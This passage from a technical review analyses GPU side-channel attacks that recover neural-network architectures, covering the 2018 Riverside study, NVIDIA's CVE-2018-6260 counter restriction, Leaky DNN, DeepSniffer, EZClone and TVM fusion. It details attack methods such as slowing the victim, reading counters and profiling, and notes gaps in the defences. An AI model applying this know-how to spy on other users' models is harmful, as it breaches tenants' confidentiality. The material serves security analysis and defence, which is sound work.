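Neither paper states how many input sizes the group tested. The sizes range from 2⁶ to 2¹⁶, so if each was double the one before, there were eleven sizes and, at ten recordings per size, 110 recordings. With the same number of recordings for each size, average recall is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of recordings, but no whole number out of 110 gives the random forest's 85.0%. Eight sizes would fit the averages, since 64, 69 and 68 correct answers out of 80 give the three in the table. However, if the standard deviations measure the spread across sizes, they don't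 all fit eight sizes, so the count remains uncertain.

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time with eight sizes and about 9% with eleven. The classifiers did far better than either, so the spy's counters contained information about the victim.

The exact scores are less reliable because they come from a small set of recordings on one model of desktop GPU, the GeForce GTX 745. The group confirmed that the leaks also existed on a K40 and a Titan V but reported no scores for those cards. The papers also don't state whether the group chose the 20 best statistics anew in each round of cross-validation. If it chose them once, using all the recordings, the test recordings influenced the choice and the scores are probably somewhat too high.

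### One number from a small network

The classifier recovered a single integer by selecting from the sizes it was trained on. The experiment didn't test whether the method could estimate other sizes.

The experiment also kept the rest of the network fixed. A fully connected layer with 2,048 inputs and 16 hidden neurons requires 32,768 multiply-adds, and so does one with 1,024 inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The two layers also have the same number of weights. A spy would have to distinguish them by the smaller differences in the data they read and write, and the experiment didn't test whether it could. The scores apply to an attacker who already knows the program and every other dimension of the network.

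The size of the input layer is also one of the least secret parts of an architecture. In a network like this one, it equals the number of values in one input, which anyone who can send the network data usually knows. A competitor would gain more from learning the number and width of the hidden layers.

Correctly identifying one of eight equally likely sizes gives three bits of information, as much as three yes-or-no answers. By the same measure, identifying the right one of the 5.4 × 10¹² candidates for VGG-16 in *Cache Telepathy* gives about 42 bits.

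Counters can carry more than three bits. With similar methods, the Riverside group identified with 93.0% precision which of 200 websites a browser was displaying. The neural-network experiment therefore shows only how much this group extracted from a very simple victim, and doesn't establish an upper limit on what a spy could learn from counters.

### Without MPS

The scores depend on MPS, which by default doesn't run programs from different users side by side. In the journal version, Naghibijouybari and colleagues also considered GPUs on which programs take turns. They launched many very short spy kernels, each doing some memory and arithmetic operations, to alternate with the victim's kernels. After a context switch, the next spy kernel runs less efficiently, for example because the victim has displaced the spy's cached data. They observed that the size of this penalty, particularly in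 the cache and memory counters, depended on the victim's parameters.

This version is closer to how strangers would normally share a GPU, and it suits a victim that launches many kernels one after another, as real neural networks do. But the paper describes it in a single paragraph and gives no scores, so there is evidence that the effect exists but little indication of how accurately a spy could use it.

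### The claims made for the result

Publicity for the study described a much larger theft. In the university's press release, *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy*, Ober (2018) wrote that the attacker extracts "the victim's secret neural network structure", giving the number of neurons in one layer of a deep network as an example. This is close to the experiment, although the network tested had only one hidden layer. The Highlander, the student newspaper, included "corporate cloud neural network structure" among the things an attacker could steal. Dark Reading's *New Side-Channel Attacks Target Graphics Processing Units* warned that the attack could expose details of an organisation's model to competitors. Two years later, UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020) listed "recovering secret machine learning models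 on GPUs on the cloud" among the team's achievements.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues made the journalists' claim themselves in 2018, writing that a spy could "reconstruct the internal structure of a neural network with high accuracy". Their abstract also refers to deriving a model's "internal parameters". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the weights, and the attack recovered none of them. The journal version repeats both claims, but it also calls the attack a proof of concept and says the group believed the same principles could extend to arbitrary machine-learning models. In 2026, Kim and colleagues described the result more precisely as inferring the number of neurons in the Rodinia program.

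## NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters

NVIDIA coordinated disclosure with the Riverside researchers and published a security notice on 9 November 2018, the month after their paper appeared. The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018), followed on 13 November. NVIDIA limited who may read the performance counters but did not change how caches and memory are shared. It added a setting to its drivers in January and February 2019 and changed the default in March.

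### Two severity scores

NVIDIA (2018) rated the flaw 2.2 out of 10, which counts as low. The US database rated it 5.5, or medium, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018). Both used version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which converts a list of ratings, called a vector, into a score. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) breaks down the higher score, and the two vectors compare as follows:

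| | NVIDIA | US database |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Local | Local |
| Attack complexity | High | Low |
| Privileges required | Low | Low |
| Action by another user | Required | None |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Loss of integrity or availability | None | None |
| Score | 2.2 | 5.5 |

For a flaw of this kind, the formula adds two numbers, one for how easy the attack is and one for how much harm it does, and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. NVIDIA's ratings give 0.765 + 1.412 = 2.177, and the database's give 1.835 + 3.595 = 5.430. About two thirds of the gap therefore comes from the confidentiality rating. If the database had matched NVIDIA on that rating alone, its score would have been 3.3.

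NVIDIA's confidentiality rating seems closer to the evidence for the attack on a neural network, since the spy recovered one layer size. The high complexity rating is also reasonable, because the attacker needs to get the spy onto the victim's GPU and needs recordings made in advance. It is less clear why NVIDIA rated the attack as requiring action by another user, unless it meant that the victim has to be running a program.

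NIST's analysts work from public information, so their high rating may be due to the public description, which mentions "access to application data processed on the GPU" but not how much data an attacker could get. The description also puts emphasis on the attacker's need for local access. This requirement is an obstacle on someone's desktop computer but not on a shared cloud GPU, where every customer has local access.

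### When the restriction became the default

NVIDIA's February 2019 bulletin covered eight vulnerabilities and listed Linux driver 418.43 and Windows driver 419.17 among the fixed versions. Mott reported in *Nvidia Patches Eight Security Vulnerabilities Across Most Product Lines* that CVE-2018-6260 required additional steps even after the update.

*Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities* quotes the release notes for 419.17, in which NVIDIA told Windows administrators to update the driver and then disable access to the counters for users who didn't need its developer tools. NVIDIA had added a control panel page for this purpose. The reviewer in PC Perspective's *GeForce Driver Updates Contain Security Fixes* (2019) did not understand why the company had left the insecure setting as the default.

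The Linux drivers changed in the same way. Driver 410.93 already had an option to restrict the counters in January, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA have put out the 410.93 driver for Linux today* (2019), and NVIDIA also announced the option in *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 415.27*. NVIDIA released driver 418.43 on 22 February, according to its *Linux x64 (AMD64/EM64T) Display Driver 418.43* (2019), and the release notes list no change to counter access since 415.27. In *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 418.56*, the announcement of the next release in the series, NVIDIA said that it now restricted the counters to administrators by default and called the earlier behaviour "more permissive".

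| Date | Driver | Access for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Linux 410.93 | Open, with an option to restrict it |
| February 2019 | Linux 418.43, Windows 419.17 | Open, with an option to restrict it |
| By 21 March 2019 | Windows 419.67 for Quadro cards | Closed by default |
| By 26 March 2019 | Linux 418.56 | Closed by default |

The Windows driver was released by 21 March 2019, when Softpedia's *The release fixes Warp and Blend system hangs and crashes* (2019) announced it. The Linux driver was released by 26 March, when aletan (2019) filed a bug report from a machine running it. NVIDIA's Windows release notes mention only that the default changed, but NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* confirms that the counters are now off for everyone except administrators.

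So administrators who only installed the February drivers did not protect their users. This is unclear from NVIDIA's current support page, which lists 418.43 and 419.17 as the first versions in which the restriction affects profiling tools. In a notice of 7 March, Deslauriers (2019), in *[USN-3904-1] NVIDIA graphics drivers vulnerability*, also told Ubuntu users that they could correct the problem by updating, and Ubuntu lists driver 390.116 as the fix. But the changelog by Milone (2019) mentions only a new parameter "to allow restricting" the counters. The driver version alone may therefore not show whether the counters were open in an experiment from early 2019.

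### What an ordinary user lost, and what remains

The restriction covers the performance counters and the hardware event system, which developers use to trace activity on the GPU. A user without the necessary rights can't collect counter readings through CUPTI, NVIDIA's programming interface for them, or through the Nsight profiling tools. This applies even to readings of the user's own kernels. The 2018 spy would therefore be unable to collect any of the measurements on its list, including cache misses, memory traffic and instruction stalls. The restriction also covers some readings about the whole machine. NVIDIA's *Version 418.197.02(Linux)/427.33(Windows)* (2021) gives the example of utilization on NVLink, the connection between GPUs.

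Naghibijouybari and colleagues had named three things a spy could measure, and the restriction removes only the counters. A program can still check how much GPU memory is free. It can also time its own work with the CPU's clock or CUDA's timing functions. Ordinary software depends on these functions, for example to compare two versions of a kernel, so NVIDIA could not easily restrict them to administrators.

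Without the counters, a spy that rereads its cached data can't count the misses its victim caused, but the rereading still takes longer than usual. The spy can measure only the total time, so it can't tell how much of the delay comes from cache misses, competition for memory or waiting for a turn on the GPU.

Performance counters are very useful to an attacker. When Li and colleagues added memory and cache counters to the kernel durations in their profiler traces, they eliminated nearly all the errors in the predicted layers. But spying is possible despite the restriction, as Kim and colleagues showed in 2026 by identifying networks by timing, with ordinary user rights.

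### Newer permissions on Linux

For years, administrators had only two options for controlling access to the counters. By default, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 9. Known Issues*, part of the Linux driver's manual, only the root user and holders of a right called CAP_SYS_ADMIN may read them. Linux divides the administrator's powers into rights called capabilities, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN is one of the broadest. The alternative was to "accept the security risk" and open the counters to every user.

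Starting with the R565 series of drivers, NVIDIA also accepts CAP_PERFMON, a narrower Linux capability for performance monitoring. It lets a developer profile programs without gaining the administrator's other powers. But NVIDIA gives holders of either capability unrestricted access to the counters, so a spy could use them as freely with CAP_PERFMON as with full administrator rights.

The R610 series introduced three permissions of NVIDIA's own, which an administrator can give to one user, a group or everyone:

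| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| profiler-context | Profiling within the user's own context |
| profiler-device | The same, plus profiling of the whole GPU |
| trace-device | Hardware tracing across the whole GPU |

Permission to profile the whole device is the more obvious danger. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gpu-metrics-set not found for GH200*, device-wide readings cover all jobs on the system, so a spy could see its victim's activity in the totals instead of inferring it from its own cache misses.

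Profiler-context is more limited and gives a user no counts from anyone else's program, but the 2018 spy used only its own counts. If an administrator gives profiler-context to every developer on a machine with a shared GPU, each of them may have what that attack required.

Whether the attack would still work depends on which counters the permission opens, and NVIDIA's support page doesn't list them. Three of the five top-ranked counters in the 2018 study measured the L2 cache or main memory, which all programs on an undivided GPU share. If NVIDIA classes these as readings of the whole device, profiler-context would give the spy much less information. If profiler-context includes the share of those readings caused by the user's own kernels, the spy would have nearly everything the 2018 method requires. An administrator can't safely assume that the permission excludes these readings.

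The new permissions apply to every GPU that a user can already access, so an administrator can't allow profiling on one card and forbid it on another. The older setting also remains in force, although NVIDIA plans to remove it. If the older setting leaves the counters open, all users have full access, whatever the new permissions are. A machine whose administrator opened the counters years ago would therefore stay open after an upgrade to R610. The driver's status flag reflects only the older setting, so it can indicate "administrators only" while some users have access through the new permissions.

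### The cost to developers

Profiling is a routine part of writing fast GPU code, and the restriction disrupted it even for people who did not share their GPU. On NVIDIA's forum, pritam01gharat asked in *nvprof* why a command-line profiler that had needed no special rights would no longer run. An NVIDIA employee linked to the company's instructions, which contained an error. After NVIDIA corrected them, several people reported that they had followed every step and still had no access. One of them was using a DGX Station, NVIDIA's own workstation. Another found that the setting took effect only after they rebuilt the files that Linux loads at startup. One developer gave up and began downgrading the driver and other software.

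In May 2019, a bug in a Windows driver for Tesla cards prevented administrators from restoring access to the counters through the control panel. NVIDIA suggested using a different driver version or mode until it could release a fix.

The simplest workaround in the forum thread was to run the profiler as administrator. This also gives administrator rights to the program being profiled, which is risky on a shared machine. A developer with a Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded systems, couldn't use this workaround because the administrator account had no access to the Python modules that the program used. NVIDIA replied that only the root user can run the profiler on these devices.

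Some developers asked for the old default back. In *Bug#1009720*, a request to the Debian Linux distribution, Kastner (2022) argued that anyone who installs Nsight Compute presumably wants to use it, so the package could enable access to the counters itself. That is sensible on a personal workstation, but on a shared server, installing the tool for one developer would expose all the others.

### Clouds and containers

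Many cloud customers work in containers, which package a program with the software it needs but use the host machine's operating system and GPU driver. The host's setting therefore applies to all of them. *Enable NVIDIA Nsight Compute Profiling for Your Customers*, a note to GPU providers by msaroufim, recommends changing the setting once on each host so that every container there can use the profiler. If two customers have containers on the same GPU, changing the setting for one also gives the other access to the counters. An administrator can instead grant the capability to a single container when starting it, which does not give other containers access.

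*How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (Kambli, March 2026), published by the cloud company Crusoe, explains how to open the counters to all users of a machine, using an H100 as the example. It doesn't mention why NVIDIA restricted them. Following the instructions requires administrator rights. When a customer rents the whole GPU, only the customer's own users gain access, so the risk is small unless they distrust one another.

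Lium's *GPU Profiling* describes the policy of a marketplace for rented GPUs. Owners can open the counters on a machine, but while the counters are open, Lium rents the machine out only as a whole, so that no other renters share it. The page notes that few GPU clouds offer open counters, although developers ask for them. A reply in the forum thread *Why profiler needs root permission?* likewise says that the risk doesn't arise on shared clusters where the scheduling software never assigns a GPU to several users at once. Such a scheduling rule also protects against timing attacks, which the restriction on counters does not.

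The H100 has a stricter confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the cloud operator as well as from other customers. When this mode is fully on, NVIDIA disables the performance counters even for administrators. A separate developer mode enables the counters for testing but lacks the security protections.

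## Recovering layer sequences and hyperparameters during training

The 2018 spy recovered one layer size from a program with a single hidden layer. *Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, June 2020) tried to recover the whole layer sequence of real image networks. The victim and the spy ran in separate virtual machines that shared a GPU. The victim used TensorFlow to train three networks: a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, and the image classifiers ZFNet and VGG-16. The spy read its own performance counters, and the attacker used the readings to infer the types, order and sizes of the victim's layers.

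### The context-switch penalty

Wei and colleagues turned MPS off, so the two programs had to take turns. The spy's counters recorded the context-switch penalty, which is the extra cache misses and memory reads that follow each of the victim's turns. The Riverside group had observed this penalty in 2019. Operations that touch more data leave a larger penalty, so the readings contain information about what the victim has just done.

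A context switch could also have a fixed overhead from saving one program's state and restoring the other's. This overhead would be useless to a spy because it would be the same after every operation. Gilman and Walls (2021), who studied how deep-learning programs share NVIDIA GPUs, saw signs that the GPU leaves registers and shared memory (fast storage inside each SM) in place between time slices. If so, the fixed overhead is probably small, and most of the penalty depends on the victim.

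Later accounts differ on what the spy measured. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* refers to "timing traces" and *Time Will Tell* (2024) to differences in execution time. But the spy collected its traces through CUPTI, and Kim and colleagues classify the attack as needing privileged access to performance counters. The difference matters because NVIDIA's restriction on counter access would not affect a spy that only timed its own kernels.

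### Slowing the victim

Each counter reading is a total over one spy kernel's run. Suppose a long spy kernel spans three of the victim's turns, in which the victim runs a convolution, a ReLU layer and a pooling layer. If these cause 5,000, 1,000 and 3,000 cache misses, the spy gets a single reading of 9,000, which many other combinations could also produce. Three short kernels, one after each turn, would give three separate readings.

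According to *Time Will Tell*, forcing the programs to take turns already gave Wei and colleagues a much higher sampling rate than MPS did. This is probably because a large convolution can fill every SM, so under MPS a spy kernel has to wait for it to finish.

The profiler still delivered readings slowly relative to the victim's operations, so Wei and colleagues slowed the victim down. Their spy launched extra lightweight kernels that took up more of the GPU's time. Each of the victim's layers then took longer to finish, which gave the spy more readings per layer.

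A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that an operation needs T milliseconds of GPU time, that the spy gets m turns for each of the victim's, and that all turns are equally long. The operation then takes (m + 1)·T milliseconds by the clock. If the profiler delivers a reading every d milliseconds:

readings per operation = (m + 1)·T / d

If a convolution needs 6 milliseconds and a profiler delivers a reading every 10 milliseconds, the spy gets about one reading with m = 1, because the convolution then takes 12 milliseconds. With m = 4, it takes 30 milliseconds and the spy gets three readings.

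Adding more spy kernels stops helping at some point, because the spy gets new information only after the victim has had a turn. On the newer GPUs that Kim and colleagues tested, a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds. If the victim uses its turns fully, the convolution in the example needs three of them, however long the spy makes it wait in between. With m = 9, the spy would get six readings, but about half of them would cover no victim activity.

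Very short operations are a problem for the same reason. For a batch of 32 images, each of VGG-16's last three convolutions takes about 3 milliseconds in the forward pass on a GPU that performs 10 trillion operations per second. The ReLU layer after it takes only about 0.05 milliseconds at a memory bandwidth of 500 gigabytes per second. The ReLU would usually share a turn with a convolution, and slowing the victim would not separate them. It might get its own turn if the victim's turn ended early, for example because the CPU had not yet launched the next kernel.

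The victim's owner can notice the slowdown. With m = 4, training takes five times as long as it would alone and 2.5 times as long as it would beside one busy neighbour. But on a GPU shared by many customers, the owner could easily attribute the slowdown to several busy neighbours.

### From readings to layers

*Time Will Tell* gives two reasons why Wei and colleagues attacked training: it takes longer than inference (running a finished network), and it repeats the same sequence of layers. The spy therefore gets many noisy recordings of the same sequence. The attacker processes them in four steps:

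1. Split the trace into training iterations, each of which handles one batch.
2. Label each reading with an operation, such as convolution or pooling, using an LSTM.
3. Combine the labels from several iterations, using further LSTMs that act as voting models.
4. Predict the hyperparameters with separate LSTMs, including the number of neurons in a fully connected layer and the number of filters, filter size and stride of a convolution.

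The voting step can remove errors that would otherwise change the number of layers. In this invented example, the true sequence is convolution, ReLU, convolution, pooling, and the first convolution is long enough for two readings:

| Reading | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution | Convolution | Convolution | Convolution |
| 2 | Convolution | Convolution | Pooling | Convolution |
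| 3 | ReLU | Convolution | ReLU | ReLU |
| 4 | Convolution | Convolution | Convolution | Convolution |
| 5 | Pooling | Pooling | Pooling | Pooling |

The attacker converts readings to layers by merging neighbouring readings that have the same label. In iteration 2, the missed ReLU makes two convolutions look like one, so the recovered sequence has only two layers and a layer error rate of 0.5. Iteration 3 has an extra pooling layer and an error rate of 0.25. A majority vote across the iterations gives the correct sequence.

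If each label is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five iterations is right at least 90% of the time, and a majority of 15 at least 98%. Real errors are not all independent. If a ReLU layer always shares a turn with a convolution, the classifier will probably miss it in every iteration, and voting will not recover it. Real iterations also don't line up as well as those in the table, since turns begin and end at different points each time. That may be why Wei and colleagues used LSTMs for the voting instead of a simple count.

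Finally, the attacker corrects the sequence with common design rules. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* gives the example of convolutions typically coming before pooling layers. A similar rule could restore a missing ReLU, because designers nearly always put an activation function after a convolution. These rules help with conventional networks, but they can also introduce errors into a correctly recovered sequence where the design is unusual, and a competitor would presumably be most interested in those parts.

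### How accurate was it?

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, puts the attack's accuracy at 76.9% to 100%. It gives one range for the whole attack rather than separate figures for operations, layers and hyperparameters, so the 76.9% and the 100% could refer to very different things.

If 76.9% were the accuracy for the number of filters in a convolution, and errors were independent, the attacker would get the filter counts of all 13 convolutions in VGG-16 right only about 3% of the time. With 95% accuracy per layer, the chance would be about 51%. An attacker with one or two wrong layers still knows a great deal about the network, but would have to train several candidates to find the right one.

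A score of 100% can also be weak evidence that the attack can infer a hyperparameter. Every convolution in VGG-16 has 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, so an attacker who always guessed these values would be right every time without measuring anything. Always guessing 512 filters would be right for six of the 13 convolutions. ZFNet is a better test of whether the attack can infer filter sizes, because its five convolutions include 7×7, 5×5 and 3×3 filters.

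Even so, the attack went well beyond the 2018 experiment. The attacker did not need to know the number of layers in advance, and the lower figure is far better than guessing if it applies to choices among several operations or sizes.

### The older driver

The spy's machine ran an older NVIDIA driver that did not restrict access to performance counters. By June 2020, new drivers had restricted access by default for more than a year. This change explains why later accounts seem to contradict each other. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes the spy as a program with user-level permission, which was enough on the old driver. Kim and colleagues describe access to the counters as privileged, which it is on current drivers.

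Whether an attacker can choose the driver depends on how the operator shares the GPU. Containers use the host's driver, so a customer in a container can't switch to an older version. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually controls its operating system and can choose which driver to install.

Such a customer is usually also the administrator of the virtual machine, so restricting the counters to administrators does little to stop them, even with a current driver. Protection has to come from the host, which the customer does not control. If the host's software rejects old drivers or denies virtual machines access to the counters, the customer's choice of driver makes no difference. A customer who rents a whole GPU may be free to install any driver, but has no other customers on that GPU to spy on.

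Assuming the old driver is therefore realistic for some virtual machines, but not for containers or ordinary shared servers. Operators who rely on the restriction need to check what each virtual machine can read as well as which driver the host runs.

They also need to check counters outside the GPU's compute units. *NVBleed* (2025) found accessible performance counters on NVLink that reveal communication patterns, and reports that they leak even across virtual machines. Within one virtual machine, the NVLink attacks identified which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. Identifying an application from a list is not evidence that a spy could reconstruct layers from these counters.

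### Three networks, all in training

Wei and colleagues tested their attack on only three networks, all plain chains in which each layer feeds only the next. ZFNet dates from 2013 and VGG-16 from 2014, and many later networks have shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the following layers. The correct order of operations does not show where each shortcut begins and ends, so the attacker would also have to infer the connections.

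Transformers would require different classifiers and design rules because they have no pooling layers to mark the network's stages. Their identical blocks might make the repeating pattern easier to find, but in 2026 *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* still described side channels in transformers as largely unexplored.

Kim and colleagues point out that studies of earlier attacks, including this one, largely overlooked whether the results hold when the victim trains on different data. Different data may not matter much for an ordinary image network if the image size and batch size stay the same. A different batch size is a more serious problem because it changes the penalties without changing the architecture.

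The results also don't carry over directly to inference. A trained network may need only a few milliseconds to process an input, and with turns of up to 2 milliseconds it could finish in two or three turns. That would leave the spy with two or three disturbances from which to infer dozens of layers. A busy server repeats the same sequence for every request, which would give the spy more recordings to combine, but the batch size can change between requests, and the software has often fused small operations into larger ones.

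## Experiments that profile the victim directly

The spies in the 2018 and 2020 experiments read counts for their own kernels to infer the victim's activity. Other researchers recorded the victim's kernels directly, with a profiler or in a scenario with a probe on the machine's wiring. The difference is easy to miss. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023), for example, lists both kinds of study in one table of attacks that use GPU profiles.

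Suppose a victim's convolution takes 3 milliseconds, reads 40 megabytes and writes 12. A profiler reports all three figures and the kernel's name. A spy process on the same GPU might measure only a 2-millisecond delay and 5,000 extra cache misses in its own kernel, which many other victim kernels could also have caused.

The spy's readings are roughly a blurred version of the victim's profile, and no classifier can restore information that the blurring removed. The best possible attack on the full profile is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible attack on the blurred version. Published scores are only a rough guide to this limit, because a better classifier might get more out of the same profile. Even a score of 100% on full profiles does not show how far accuracy would fall if the attack had to use the spy's readings.

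### What DeepSniffer records

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of their 2019 paper, assumes that the attacker has physical access to one device and wants to attack every other device that runs the same network. The attacker can use electromagnetic emissions to measure each kernel's duration and the amount of data it reads and writes. With probes on the memory bus and the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU to the GPU, the attacker also gets the address of every memory access. Encrypting the data would not stop the attack, because it doesn't use the data's contents.

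The group ran the networks on a Tesla K40 and emulated a probe with the GPU's performance counters instead of building one, so their measurements were probably cleaner than a real attacker's.

The attack describes each kernel by up to five numbers:

- its duration
- the amount of data it reads from memory
- the amount it writes
- the ratio of its input to its output, taking the previous kernel's output as the input
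- its dependency distance, which is how far back in the sequence the attacker has to go to find the earliest kernel whose output it uses

In a plain chain, the dependency distance is usually 1. It is larger for an addition layer at the end of a shortcut, which combines the latest output with one from several kernels earlier. The attacker needs memory addresses to calculate this distance, and can get them only with bus probes.

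### Borrowing from speech recognition

The five numbers often don't identify a kernel. Without context, Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of kernels, and more than 50% in deeper networks, according to the conference version. They therefore treated the problem like speech recognition, in which a program turns a series of sounds into words and uses the surrounding words to resolve unclear ones.

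An LSTM gives each kernel a probability for each of seven layer types. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) then searches for the most probable layer sequence. CTC suits this task because a convolution can take one kernel or more than ten. It adds a blank label, merges identical neighbouring labels, and then deletes the blanks. If the labels for five kernels are convolution, convolution, blank, convolution and ReLU, the result is two convolutions followed by a ReLU.

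The group generated 8,500 random networks, trained the LSTM on 80% of them and validated it on the rest. The generator combined plain chains, shortcuts and parallel branches, and chose layer sizes at random. The group then tested the attack on published networks. The attack can output any sequence of the seven layer types, so it counts as architecture reconstruction. But the random networks followed some common design rules, such as placing fully connected layers only where the data had become small, so a very unusual network might be harder to reconstruct.

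| Network | Memory addresses used | Layer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | No | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | Yes | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 0.068 |
| NASNet-Large | Yes | 0.144 |

A low error rate can still mean many mistakes in a deep network. VGG-19 has about 42 layers, so its error rate corresponds to less than one edit on average. ResNet-152 has about 510 layers, counting each batch normalization and addition, so its error rate corresponds to about 35 edits, and the attacker doesn't know where they are.

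Using context greatly reduced errors. On random networks with complex connections, a classifier that looked at each kernel separately had an error rate of 0.5, compared with about 0.10 for the full method. On plain chains, the rates were 0.18 and 0.065.

### Connections, sizes and adversarial examples

To find the connections between layers, the attacker looks for addresses that one layer writes and a later layer reads. During inference, the network reads its weights and input images but doesn't write to them, so any data that it writes and later reads must be a layer's output. A few such addresses are enough to show that two layers are connected.

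The layer sizes are less certain because many combinations of dimensions can produce the same amount of input and output data. The group estimated that amount with up to 98% accuracy for most layer types. To pick the dimensions, they assumed square inputs and a stride of 1, tried filter widths of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and chose at random among the combinations that fit.

They then tested whether such an imperfect copy was useful for making adversarial examples. The victim was ResNet-18, for which the predicted layer sequence had an error rate of 0.032. In each test, they trained four substitute networks and altered images so that the substitutes would assign them to a particular wrong class. They started from 1,000 images in ten classes and counted how often the victim also assigned the altered images to the intended wrong class.

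| Substitute networks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, SqueezeNet, Inception and a DenseNet | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other ResNets | 43.0% |
| Extracted architecture, with four sets of dimensions | 75.9% |

An attacker who knew only that the victim was a ResNet would already have reached 43%, about a third of the way from 25.5% to 75.9%. None of the four extracted versions had the same dimensions as ResNet-18, so for this purpose the layer sequence and connections seem to matter more than exact sizes. These figures are for a single victim. The comparison also didn't include substitutes with ResNet-18's true architecture, so it doesn't show how much the remaining errors weakened the attack.

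### EZClone uses totals instead of a sequence

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues ignored the order of the kernels. They used nvprof, NVIDIA's older command-line profiler, in a mode that summarizes a whole run. The profile lists each kernel's name, number of calls, and total, average, shortest and longest times. It also includes the program's calls to CUDA and the GPU's clock speed, temperature and power. Each profile covered ten inferences on an input of zeros, with no other program using the GPU.

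The candidates were the 36 image classifiers in a 2021 version of PyTorch's vision library. The group recorded 50 profiles of each on a Quadro RTX 8000, trained seven types of classifier on 38 of them and tested on the other 12. A random forest identified every test profile correctly. It and three other classifiers needed only three features to do about as well as with hundreds:

- the total time in a kernel that compares arrays of numbers
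- the average time per call of a batch normalization kernel
- the total time in a convolution kernel

Three numbers are enough because they hardly change between runs. A network launches the same kernels for every input of a given size, and it processes each one in almost the same time when nothing else is using the GPU. For five of the seven classifiers, one profile per candidate worked as well as 38, which reduced preparation time from about 17 hours to under 30 minutes.

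The profiler also shows the attacker which kernel each timing belongs to. Some kernel names include the algorithm, such as "winograd". Given only the presence or absence of certain kernels, most of the classifiers still identified more than half of the test profiles. The random forest identified 60% of them from clock speed, temperature and power alone.

### Less information about the victim

In a real attack, the victim may differ from the networks that the attacker profiled. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested several such differences, using the 25 most useful kernel features:

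| How the victim differed | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and number of output classes | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with half of the weights pruned | 100% | 100% |
| Training data, output classes and GPU (profiles from an RTX 8000, victim on a Tesla T4) | 41.7% | 72.2% |
| The same, with the GPUs exchanged | 44.4% | 75.0% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/36, so each network probably had one test profile, and 72.2% means 26 correct answers out of 36. Pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero, made little difference because PyTorch still does the multiplications by zero. Software that skips them would change the profile.

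Changing the GPU was a much bigger problem. Naive Bayes still chose the correct family for 97.2% of the victims, and the 43% result for other ResNets suggests that knowing the family would help in making adversarial examples.

None of these tests used an architecture missing from the list of candidates. The closest test used a known network with a different number of output classes, which changes only the final layer. The 100% score therefore measures how well the method identifies known models and doesn't show that it can recover a new design.

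The attacker also needs a lot of access, because nvprof requires administrator rights by default. The group's main scenario is therefore a company that gives customers its network as an executable file, which the attacker runs and profiles on their own machine. This is a realistic threat to licensed software, but the attacker owns the GPU rather than sharing it with the victim.

In the paper's second attack, the attacker replaces the victim's copy of PyTorch with one that turns on PyTorch's profiler. The profiler records the layers' settings, so the attacker reads most of the design directly instead of inferring it. The group's software rebuilt all the vision networks from these records.

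*InferNet*, a 2026 extension of this work by Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, tested classifiers on victims that used a different framework from the one in the training data. TensorFlow and PyTorch launch largely different kernels for the same network. The best classifier trained on PyTorch profiles identified only 58.2% of TensorFlow networks, and the best trained on TensorFlow profiles identified 64.1% of PyTorch networks. Training on profiles from both brought the random forest back to 100%. *InferNet* assumes an attacker without administrator rights and argues that some clouds still allow profiling or offer old versions of NVIDIA's tools. An old tool alone would not restore access to the performance counters, because the restriction is in the driver.

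### Networks optimized by a compiler

The LSTM and CTC method is also limited when a compiler combines several operations into one kernel, as the open-source compiler *TVM* (2018) does with operator fusion. Li and colleagues, who trained layer predictors to test a defence, give an example of a Winograd convolution split over two kernels, the second of which also performs an addition and a ReLU.

CTC can output at most one label per kernel. If the compiler puts a convolution, an addition and a ReLU into a single kernel, the method can't list all three, however accurate the measurements are. An attacker could add labels for common combinations, such as "convolution with ReLU", but would then have to work out which combinations the compiler produces.

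Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, report that earlier attacks fail on networks optimized with TVM. Their own attack has two phases:

1. A recurrent network with attention learns from GPU traces how TVM fuses operations within and between layers. It uses these patterns to predict the distribution of operations.
2. Another model learns how operations and layers follow one another over time, and predicts the layer sequence.

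Existing methods also had trouble learning from fused traces, so the group developed a new way to encode the sequences for training. They report better results than earlier attacks for both convolutional networks and recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step.

Fusion therefore doesn't reliably hide a network from an attacker who can train on the same compiler's output. It can still remove some details completely, such as a batch normalization layer that the compiler has merged into a convolution's weights.

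### Transformers and language models

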